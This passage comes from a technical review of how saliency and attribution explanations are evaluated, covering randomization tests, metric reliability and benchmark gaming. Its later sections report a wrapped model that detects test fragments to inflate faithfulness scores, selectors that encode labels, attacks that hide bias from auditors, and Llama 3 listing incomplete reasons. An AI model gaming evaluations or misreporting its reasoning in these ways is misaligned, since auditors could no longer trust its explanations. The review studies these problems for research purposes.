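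These arguments explain much of the similarity under partial randomization, but they don't justify Guided Backpropagation's results. Its maps for Inception v3, which has no skip connections, were still unchanged at the end of the cascade, when no trained layers remained. Some resemblance would be reasonable even then, because random convolutional networks respond to edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a single random 3 × 3 filter followed by ReLUs, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge. But for two maps to be indistinguishable, training would have to make almost no difference to which pixels matter, which is hard to believe of a network whose top five guesses include the right class 93.9% of the time after training.

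The failure also has a mathematical explanation. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that LRP, Excitation Backprop (from the paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced the pointing game) and several other methods fail the test along with Guided Backpropagation. All of them modify the backward pass. In many such methods, each layer in effect multiplies the scores by a matrix of non-negative numbers, and after enough layers different starting scores give nearly the same result. For example, suppose the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), "cat" starts as (1, 0) and "dog" starts as (0, 1). They become (2, 1) and (1, 2) after one multiplication, and (14, 13) and (13, 14) after three, so the maps for cat and dog look almost identical.

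This is called convergence to a rank-1 matrix, which can pass on only one pattern. The researchers measured it layer by layer in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and found it in every modified method they analysed except DeepLIFT. The finding doesn't apply to every version of LRP, since ε-LRP matches gradient × input on ReLU networks and can include negative scores. For the affected methods, the benign explanation by Binder and colleagues must be incomplete. If a map barely depends on whether the user chose "cat" or "dog", it can't explain why the network preferred one to the other, and we can establish this without a similarity score after randomization.

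### Two repaired versions

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues propose two new versions of the test. Two of the four researchers had worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues.

They also randomized the network starting with the lowest layer instead of the highest. In both orders, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance, about 0.1%, after the first step. But starting from the bottom made the maps change faster and shrank the differences between attribution methods, though the methods' rankings changed only slightly. Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions, no longer seemed almost unaffected by the weights.

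The smooth version of the test reduces the advantage of noisy maps. For each photograph, the tester makes 50 copies with a little random noise, averages their maps for the original network, does the same for the randomized network and compares the two averages. This raised the similarity for the gradient and SmoothGrad, which made their results worse, while LRP-z⁺ and Guided Backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Because these reductions are modest, either noise accounts for only a small part of the gap or averaging 50 copies leaves much of the noise in place. Hedström and colleagues concede that noisiness may be a real property of an attribution method, in which case removing it changes what the tester is evaluating.

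The efficient version randomizes the whole network at once and drops the comparison between maps. It measures whether the map has become more complex. The tester sorts the scores into 100 bins, finds the share pᵢ of pixels in each bin and computes the entropy ξ, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

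Here e is the original map and ê is the map of the randomized network. The idea is that a random network's output carries less information, so a faithful map should become more disordered. Suppose 80% of the original map's scores fall into one bin and 20% into another, which gives an entropy of 0.50. If the shares become 50% each, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the metric's score is 0.19 / 0.50, or about 0.39.

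This version can detect a fake method that returns random numbers, because that method's maps are equally disordered before and after randomization. Random attributions consistently ranked lower than on the original test, though in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below them. Guided Backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was best on every dataset and network.

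Entropy creates a new problem because it doesn't depend on where the scores are. If randomization moved all the highlighting from the dog to the sky but kept the same mix of high and low scores, entropy would stay the same and the result would be zero. The original test would correctly count that as a large change.

Hedström and colleagues checked all three versions for consistency, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a metric stays stable under small disturbances and reacts to large ones. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and attribution methods, the average was 0.65 for the efficient version, 0.62 for the smooth one and 0.61 for the original. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16 cases, often by less than the margin of error. This slight gain in reliability doesn't show whether either version is better at identifying faithful maps.

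### Passing the test and ranking by it

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change if the model's behaviour changes, but they object to using the amount of change to rank methods that have all passed the test. A map that changes by 90% isn't necessarily more faithful than one that changes by 60%, because the first may be noisier, or the second may correctly preserve what the lower layers ignore.

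The randomization test has no agreed pass mark, even when used only as a pass-or-fail test. Adebayo and colleagues gave verdicts without a numerical threshold. Hedström and colleagues count any degree of change as a pass, and by that standard every method they tested passes, including Guided Backpropagation. One possible reference point is the similarity between the maps of two networks trained separately on the same task. If the maps of a trained network and a random network are just as similar, they show no sign of what training did.

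Sarpong and Commey call the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task. A method can also be designed to pass. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute a map for every possible label and make the labels compete for each pixel, which removes the less relevant pixels from the map. They give some theoretical justification, and comparing labels is a sensible way to find evidence for one class over another. But in a random network, the label that wins each pixel is largely arbitrary, so the maps would change after randomization even if the competition had not made them more faithful.

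Passing the test is necessary only if the two networks rely on different features, since otherwise a faithful method doesn't have to change its maps. Partial randomization doesn't guarantee that the networks differ in this way.

Researchers still use the amount of change as a score. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers and scores each explanation as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after, so that higher scores indicate more dependence on the weights. Pure noise would score close to 1, the maximum, and a map whose values all changed sign would score 0, the same as an unchanged map. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticisms by Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, but it too randomizes only some layers, the last three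 of VGG-16.

The same issue arises in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), which applies the test to 200 chest X-rays and two networks. It randomizes the output layer and then the last block of layers below it, but leaves all the lower layers trained. If the maps remained similar, the attribution method might not depend on the model, or the lower layers might still respond to the same parts of the chest. Randomizing the remaining layers would help distinguish these explanations.

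## Measuring whether evaluation metrics agree with themselves and each other

Researchers found the flaws in the deletion, retraining and randomization tests one at a time, often by constructing a case where the right result was obvious. Tomsett and colleagues looked for checks that anyone could run on a metric without such a case. They tested reliability, meaning whether a metric's results are consistent. They couldn't test validity because that requires knowing the correct attributions, and they had given up an attempt to construct some.

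A metric must be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues found a metric that was consistent but useless. It checks whether the model's output rises every time the tester adds the next feature in order of importance, and the result was "false" for nearly every attribution method. To compare methods with it, they had to replace the yes-or-no result with a percentage.

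### Agreement from one image to the next

Psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, has standard ways to measure reliability when nobody knows the right answer. One is to check whether different raters agree, as when several examiners rank the same essays. Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a rater. If a metric ranks SHAP first on one image and last on the next, the raters disagree.

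They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 that classified 86% of the test images correctly. They then used all 10,000 test images to compare four attribution methods: the magnitude of the gradient, gradient × input, DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that returns only positive scores). They added a Sobel edge detector as a baseline.

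The study tested AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first (MoRF), AOPC with the least relevant removed first (LeRF), and a single-pixel correlation, which replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the fall in output with the pixel's attribution score. AOPC replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, and the correlation used the same 100 randomly chosen pixels in every image. Both were run with the dataset's mean colour and with random colours as replacements. The study left out ROAR because it scores an attribution method as a whole and can't score a single map.

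To measure agreement between images, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings of the methods on different images, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image. An alpha of 0 means the rankings agree no more than random ones would, and a negative value means they disagree systematically.

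Suppose a metric compares two methods, A and B, and A wins on 80% of a large set of images. Two images picked at random give different winners with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If a coin toss decided each winner, that probability would be 0.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and A would have to win on about 90% of the images to reach that threshold.

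All of the metrics fell short of that level:

| Metric | Mean colour, edge detector included | Random colours, edge detector included | Mean colour, edge detector excluded | Random colours, edge detector excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
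| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Even the highest value, 0.48, depended partly on the edge detector. Its MoRF scores were poor fairly consistently across images, and when Tomsett and colleagues left it out, alpha fell to 0.37.

The average result can be reliable even when alpha is low. If method A beats method B on 60% of 10,000 images, alpha is only 0.04, but there is little doubt about which wins more often. The confidence intervals around the average AOPC scores were so narrow that they barely showed on the graphs. Someone choosing one method for a whole dataset can use the average if the metric is valid. But for a doctor looking at one X-ray, the method that wins on average may be the worse one.

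The low values may also partly reflect real differences between images. If one attribution method is better on frogs and another on ships, a perfect metric will rank them differently on the two classes. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores on all their metrics depended on the class of the image. Maps of frogs, for example, generally did better than others on MoRF and worse on LeRF. We can't tell from alpha alone whether a metric is inconsistent or the quality of the attribution methods varies between images.

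Another of their checks, whether two attribution methods' scores rise and fall together from image to image, is similarly ambiguous. Without the edge detector, the average correlation ranged from 0.13 for the single-pixel correlation metric to 0.67 for MoRF. They count a high value as good reliability, but it could also arise because some images are fragile, so that the output collapses whichever pixels the tester removes. A metric that measured only this fragility and ignored the attributions would score perfectly on this check.

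### When metrics rank methods in opposite orders

When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input scored best if the mean colour replaced them, and DeepSHAP scored best if random colours did. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, both replacements produced the same ranking, the reverse of the one from removing the most relevant first. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, DeepSHAP came third and gradient × input came last.

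Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, such as a clear sky. Replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little that the network uses to recognize a ship, which helps the edge detector with LeRF. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't erase the edge, which hurts edge-like maps with MoRF.

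The other reason is that the network's output often had almost no room to rise. A LeRF test first removes the pixels with the most negative scores, which should raise the output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. The two methods that give negative scores did worse than random on the full set of images but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 80% or less.

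Tomsett and colleagues also correlated pairs of metrics across images, separately for each attribution method. In the table, AOPC is measured after 100 pixels, with the mean colour unless the row says otherwise:

| Metrics compared | Gradient magnitude | Gradient × input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
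| Single-pixel correlation and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with mean colour and with random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The signs in the LeRF rows are ambiguous because lower is better for LeRF, higher is better for the other two metrics, and Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing the LeRF scores. If they didn't reverse them, the negative values show weak agreement, but the 0.77 for DeepSHAP shows strong disagreement. If they did, the negative values show weak disagreement and the 0.77 shows strong agreement. Either way, at least one pair of metrics that should measure the same thing disagrees. Changing only the fill-in, with the same pixels removed in the same order, lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.77.

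These results come from one model and one task, and Tomsett and colleagues present them only to illustrate that metrics can be unreliable. They advise users to repeat the checks on their own data and model. Gevaert and colleagues ran a similar analysis with more metrics and attribution methods on eight datasets. They too found that the metrics seem to measure different concepts, and that results on one dataset don't necessarily carry over to another. They therefore recommend a separate benchmark for each use.

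Some metrics agree almost perfectly. Stassin and colleagues compared 14 metrics using nine attribution methods and three dummy maps: random numbers, a Sobel filter and a bright spot in the middle of the image. They averaged each metric's scores over 2,000 images, then used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting rankings of the methods. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. They called two metrics potentially redundant if tau was above 0.9, meaning that about 95% of the pairs of methods come in the same order.

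Two pairs of metrics were redundant on ImageNet, and neither pair measures faithfulness. The first pair measures how concentrated a map is, using two different formulas, and the tau between them was 0.97 on one network and 1.0 on the other. The second pair measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. One metric uses the average change and the other uses the largest, and the tau between them was 0.91 and 1.0. The metrics in each pair agree because they make nearly the same calculation on the map, so using both gives little new evidence about the attribution method.

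### Small noise and large disruption

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) ranked the same three attribution methods with two faithfulness metrics, and the plain gradient came first on one and last on the other. Nobody can check directly which ranking is right, but a tester can change the image or the network and see whether the prediction changes. The paper's framework, MetaQuantus, uses such changes to check a metric's reliability.

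A minor perturbation leaves the predicted class the same, and a disruptive one changes it. To perturb an image slightly, the tester might add random values between −0.001 and 0.001 to its pixels. To disrupt it, the tester might add values between 0 and 1. To perturb the network, the tester multiplies every weight by a random number centred on 1, with a small or large spread. The tester then recomputes the attributions and the metric and records four scores, each from 0 to 1:

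- Steady scores. After a minor perturbation, a statistical test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) compares the metric's new scores with the old ones. The result is the average p-value, which is high when the test finds no consistent shift.
- Steady ranks. This is the share of attribution methods that keep their rank after a minor perturbation. If the metric's scores for three methods change from 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66 to 0.80, 0.79 and 0.66, the top two swap places and one in three keeps its rank.
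- Shift. After a disruptive perturbation, the same statistical test should find a difference, so the result is one minus the average p-value.
- Worse scores. This is the share of the metric's scores that get worse after a disruptive perturbation.

The average of the four is the metric's overall score. Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on ImageNet and three smaller collections. They also made two dummy metrics that ignore the model, the image and the explanation, one of which always returns the same scores while the other returns random ones. Averaged over the image and network perturbations, the results for the dummies and for five of the ten metrics on ImageNet were:

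| Metric | Steady scores | Steady ranks | Shift | Worse scores | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Randomization test | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Complexity (entropy of the map) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Pointing game | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Dummy with constant scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
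| Dummy with random scores | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Deletion and the randomization test did best on ImageNet. Across all four datasets, the best categories of metrics were randomization and robustness, which measures how stable a map is under small changes to the image. Hedström and colleagues suggest that these metrics did well because they already include some randomness.

The pointing game's scores hardly changed under disruption. The paper attributes this to large boxes around the objects, which make the game easy. On MNIST, where the boxes cover about a third of the image on average, the pointing game scored exactly like the constant dummy in one of the two tests. Its scores did not change at all when the network's prediction did.

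Faithfulness correlation, which removes random sets of features, was the weakest metric at keeping ranks steady under noise too small to change the prediction. It scored 0.34, about what chance would give, since random rankings of three attribution methods would match a third of the time. The noise may not have been the cause, because the metric draws new random features and fill-ins each time, so the ranking might change as much if the tester ran it twice without adding noise. Averaging over more draws might help, and the result doesn't show that the idea behind the metric is wrong.

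The overall score can mislead. The constant dummy scores 0.50 and faithfulness correlation scores 0.48, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Hedström and colleagues point out that each dummy clearly fails at least one of the four separate scores, so a user should look at all of them.

Another problem is that p-values show whether a shift is consistent but not how large it is. On MNIST, the complexity metric kept every method's rank but got only 0.009 for score steadiness in one of the tests. A tiny rise in the score for every image would produce that result. If the noise instead moves scores up and down at random, the p-values average about one half, which is close to what most of the metrics got.

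The two disruption scores also assume that explanations should look worse after a disruption, which isn't always true. The earlier model f = 3a + b outputs 5 when a = 1 and b = 2. If a positive output means "approve" and a negative one means "refuse", a disruption that changes the model to −3a + b flips the decision, because the output falls to −1. Gradient × input gives (3, 2) for the old model and (−3, 2) for the new one. Both explanations exactly match how much the output drops when we set each feature to zero. A valid metric of faithfulness would give both a perfect score, so MetaQuantus would give that metric 0 for shift and 0 for worse scores, the same as the constant dummy.

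Hedström and colleagues also used the framework to choose settings for faithfulness correlation. They tried three fill-ins and four sizes of feature set on ImageNet. The mean colour with sets of 102 features did best, but all 12 combinations were about equally reliable. They may still favour different attribution methods, since Tomsett and colleagues' experiment showed that two fill-ins can rank different methods first.

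In another experiment, Hedström and colleagues correlated the metrics' four-score profiles and found that metrics in the same category, such as faithfulness, had more similar profiles than metrics in different categories. They contrast this with the weak correlations that Tomsett and colleagues reported. But two metrics can be equally reliable, and so have the same profile, while measuring different things. Hedström and colleagues say that more research is needed on whether metrics in one category measure the same concept.

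### Error or different questions

Two metrics can disagree even when both are free of error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this with an invented four-feature model that outputs 20 when all features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Keeping only the first two features gives an output of 1, the middle two 7, and the last two 6.

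The proof compares three attributions using sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a metric called infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's score and the fall in output when that feature is removed. The other two metrics use only the two highest-scored features:

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
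|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one metric, and every two metrics rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The first attribution predicts the effect of removing any one feature, the second identifies the pair of features that best preserves the output when kept alone, and the third identifies the pair whose removal lowers the output most. Neither noise nor a disputed choice of fill-in causes these reversals. The proof shows that they can happen even in a model whose output never falls when a feature is added, but it doesn't show how common they are in trained networks.

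The paper distinguishes three possible sources of disagreement. Researchers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They may share an incomplete idea and fill it in differently. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use procedures with different errors. The paper argues that the second source explains most of the differences among the eight metrics it examines. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a list of scores can be read as a prediction about small changes, a ranking or a selection of important features.

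If that is right, the choice of metric should depend on how people will use the explanation. The paper's example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley rule gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries.

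But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The Shapley values divide the total correctly, but the notice is also supposed to help people find errors and improve their applications. Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone doesn't always work either, because it misses factors that can replace each other.

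This argument accounts for some of the disagreement that Tomsett and colleagues found. MoRF tests the top of a ranking and LeRF the bottom, so an attribution method could do well on one and badly on the other without either result being wrong. The argument is less convincing for the disagreement between the two fill-ins. Researchers replace pixels with the mean colour to remove the pixels' information, not to learn how the network responds to that particular colour. If random colours give a different winner, at least one fill-in is a poor way to remove that information. The paper leaves open whether the choice of fill-in is part of the question or a source of error.

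Differences in what metrics measure also can't explain why faithfulness correlation ranked methods almost at random after imperceptible noise, since it was meant to measure the same property before and after. Even if two metrics measure different properties, either may measure its own badly. The edge detector's success on LeRF could mean that the network ignores flat areas of colour, or only that replacing them with the mean colour barely changes them. More measurements of agreement can't settle which, because both fill-ins gave the same LeRF ranking.

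## Raising a metric's score without a better explanation

Tomsett and colleagues and Hedström and colleagues checked metrics on attributions that nobody had designed to score well. A metric could do well on such checks and still fail once people try to raise its score. For example, a teacher might notice that pupils who use rare words tend to write better essays, and start grading essays by counting rare words. The grades may be reasonable until the pupils find out and add rare words without improving their essays. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

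A metric that correlates with faithfulness on ordinary cases may not do so on others. Anyone who optimizes the metric will favor whatever raises the score, including explanations that score higher without being more faithful. Schuff and colleagues found signs of this on the leaderboard for HotpotQA, a task where a system answers a question and selects the sentences that support its answer. The automatic scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations and became less informative the more researchers used them.

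### A model that recognizes the test

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to raise the ERASER benchmark's two faithfulness scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, without changing any explanation. The paper reverses the usual sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores.

Both measures require the tester to run the model on fragments: the text without its highest-scored words, or those words alone. Fragments are easy to tell from whole texts. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to do this, using the language model BERT, and wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. The wrapped model works as follows:

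1. If the input looks like a whole text, return the original classifier's output.
2. If it looks like the explanation words for some class, return a confidence of 1 for that class.
3. If it looks like a text without the explanation words for some class, return 0 for that class and 1 for another.

Suppose the original classifier is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great" is positive, and 40% confident after the tester removes the explanation words. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapped model is also 70% confident about the whole review, but it returns 0 when those words are removed, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.7.

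For each attribution method, Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector and used the top-scored 10% of the words as the explanation. These are the results on film reviews:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, wrapped model | Sufficiency, original model | Sufficiency, wrapped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
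| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of how well it predicts the labels, stayed at 92.4. It fell on two of the five datasets, by at most 1.5 points.

With the wrapped model, randomly chosen words got a comprehensiveness of 0.65, while the best method on the original model got 0.38. The 0.65 may be wrong, because the paper prints identical rows for random words on film reviews and on yes/no questions, probably by a copying error. But on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, random words also rose from 0.10 to 0.75 with the wrapped model, higher than the 0.31 that the best method got on the original model.

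These scores are close to the maximum. Let c be the model's confidence on the whole text, e the explanation words and x∖e the rest of the text. The sum of the two scores is

$$\underbrace{f(e) - c}_{\text{sufficiency}} + \underbrace{c - f(x \setminus e)}_{\text{comprehensiveness}} = f(e) - f(x \setminus e)$$

Both remaining terms are confidences between 0 and 1, so the sum can't exceed 1. For example, when c is 0.7, sufficiency can reach 0.3 and comprehensiveness 0.7. On film reviews, the average sum rose from 0.14 to 0.78. On the yes/no questions, LIME with the wrapped model reached 1.00 after rounding.

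Most of the gain was in comprehensiveness because it had more room to rise. Without the explanation words, the original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average, and the wrapper cut this to 1.6%. With only the explanation words, the original classifier was already 85.8% confident, so raising this to 100% added less.

### Whether the metric made a mistake

One could object that the wrapped model is a different function from the original, and that the metrics describe it correctly. Its confidence falls sharply when the tester removes the explanation words. If comprehensiveness is defined as the size of that fall, 0.89 is correct for the wrapped model and 0.18 for the original.

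Hsia and colleagues' argument implies a reply to this objection, though they don't discuss it directly. Users want to know how a model handles real documents, which the paper calls the population of interest. On those documents, the predictions and explanations are the same as before, so the explanations can't have become more faithful to anything the users care about. They add that optimizing a benchmark is fine, since that is what benchmarks are for. Efforts to reduce errors on ImageNet, for example, led to real advances in computer vision. Likewise, people shouldn't be able to do well on a benchmark for explanations without producing better explanations.

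The objection is right that the metrics are calculated correctly, but they measure the model's response to fragments, which is not necessarily evidence about whole texts. The objection is weakest when the explanation consists of random words. A detector trained on texts with random gaps cannot learn which words matter, so the wrapped model's confidence should collapse whichever tenth of the words is missing. Confidence does fall when the words in the explanation are removed, but those words are no more important than the others. A tester could discover this by removing a different random tenth and comparing the results.

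The reply also does not account for the fact that LIME queries a model on altered texts, some of which the detector may recognize as fragments. LIME's explanations are therefore certain to stay the same only if it queries the original classifier instead of the wrapper.

The wrapper is useful only to someone who controls the model, so it threatens a leaderboard where entrants submit a model together with its explanations, but not a comparison of several attribution methods on one fixed model. Even in such a comparison, a model without the wrapper may respond to fragments in ways its training never determined, as in Hase and colleagues' example of the mask symbol. Other attacks change the explanations instead of the scores, and some can hide a model's bias from auditors.

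### Explanations that encode the label

In some systems, a selector picks a few words or pixels, and a predictor sees only those and outputs the label. The selection is supposed to explain the label. Hsia and colleagues describe a selector that picks a full stop whenever a review is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The predictor can then be right every time, although the punctuation is not evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film. The selector has classified the review itself and encoded the answer in its choice of punctuation, much as the shape of the holes can reveal the class to a retrained network.

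Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that real systems learn such codes. They trained L2X, which trains the selector and the predictor together, to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel per image. It was right 96.0% of the time. The pixel's position can identify the digit even though its brightness can't, because the selector needs only ten of the image's 784 positions, one for each digit. They also prove that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the training objective of such systems leads them to select at most one feature.

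Retraining a model on the selected pixels, as in ROAR, wouldn't expose the code, because the new model could learn it too. Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed EVAL-X, which uses a separate evaluator model. During training, a coin toss decides whether each pixel of each image is visible, so the positions of the visible pixels carry no information about the digit. The evaluator can learn only what the pixels' values reveal. The tester then shows it the selected pixels and measures its accuracy:

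| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. INVASE, like L2X, trains its selector and predictor together. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X trains its evaluator. Its lead therefore comes partly from resembling the metric used to evaluate it, an advantage Ju and colleagues described. But REAL-X did use pixel values more than the other methods did, as it was designed to.

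### Scoring well on EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues then found two ways to get high EVAL-X scores with explanations made only from the predicted label. They tested these on film reviews and counted an explanation as caught if accuracy under EVAL-X was more than 10% below the system's own.

The first way uses a program that counts how often each word appears in positive and in negative training reviews. When the classifier predicts "negative", the program outputs the words in the review that are most typical of negative reviews. With ten words, accuracy under EVAL-X was 83.7%, compared with 92.5% for the system itself, so the test didn't detect this method. With 100 words, accuracy was 92.4%.

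The second way to raise the score is to exploit the evaluator. Someone who has its weights can search the review for any single word that makes it output the predicted label, so that the two accuracies match. Someone without the weights can train substitute evaluators, because the training procedure is simple and the data are the same. Hsia and colleagues trained four substitutes and chose words by their vote. With 100 words chosen this way, accuracy under EVAL-X was 91.0%.

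The two results don't show quite the same thing. A word like "dreadful" is evidence that a review is negative, so EVAL-X correctly scores the first method's words as predictive of the label. But the score doesn't show whether the classifier relied on them. The first method would give the same explanation for any other classifier that made the same prediction. The second method is closer to the example of the comma and the full stop, because the evaluator may be wrong to treat the chosen word as evidence for the label.

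### A definition of encoding

Until 2024, researchers recognized encoding by example. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave it a formal definition. An explanation consists of a selection v (which features it shows) and their values a. Let E_v be 1 if the method selects v for this input and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, the label y still depends on E_v when we already know the values:

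$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

Suppose every review contains both a comma and a full stop, and a selector picks the comma for one label and the full stop for the other. The presence of a full stop then gives no information about the label, but the selector's choice of the full stop identifies it exactly, so the selector encodes the label. A selector that always picks the same words doesn't encode the label, because its choice is the same for every review.

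The definition also covers a less obvious kind of encoding. Suppose a, b and c are fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. A method that may show only one feature selects a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. It selects the relevant feature each time but never shows c, which determines whether a or b is relevant. Someone who knows only the value of a can predict the label correctly with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who also knows that the method selected a can infer that c = 1 and predict the label correctly with probability 0.9.

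Puli and colleagues compute the EVAL-X score as the average log probability of the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. The encoding method scores 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44. An explanation that always shows *a* doesn't encode, but it scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61, so EVAL-X ranks it below the encoding explanation.

They also prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score can't encode. To reach that score, the selected values must predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the choice of which values to show can't add any information about the label. In the coin example, this requires showing c together with a or b, for a score of −0.33. The theorem limits what we can conclude from Hsia and colleagues' experiment but doesn't contradict their results, because they measured accuracy. If a whole review makes the evaluator 99% sure of the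 right label and a single word makes it 60% sure, both count as correct. The logarithms of those probabilities are −0.01 and −0.51, so the word's score is far from the best possible. The guarantee also doesn't hold when the explanation has to be short, as explanations for people usually do.

Puli and colleagues' own metric, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \times I(E_v; y \mid x_v)$$

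The penalty is the average information that the selection gives about the label beyond what the selected values give. In the coin example, it is about 0.10. With α = 20, the value used in the paper's experiments, the encoding method's score falls to about −2.5, while the score for always showing *a* stays at −0.61. When the two labels are equally common, an explanation that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69, so a lower score is a warning sign of encoding.

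They used this to test Llama 3, a language model, on short artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either ended the review or was an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model to judge the sentiment and list all the words it had based its judgment on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

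STRIPE-X needs trained models to estimate its terms, and errors in those estimates can produce false alarms. The α it needs also depends on how strongly an explanation encodes, so at any fixed α, an explanation that encodes only slightly can still outrank one that does not encode. An explanation can also be worthless without encoding. In the coin example, always showing only c scores −0.69, higher than the encoding method, although c alone gives no information about the label.

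### Choosing the settings that favour a method

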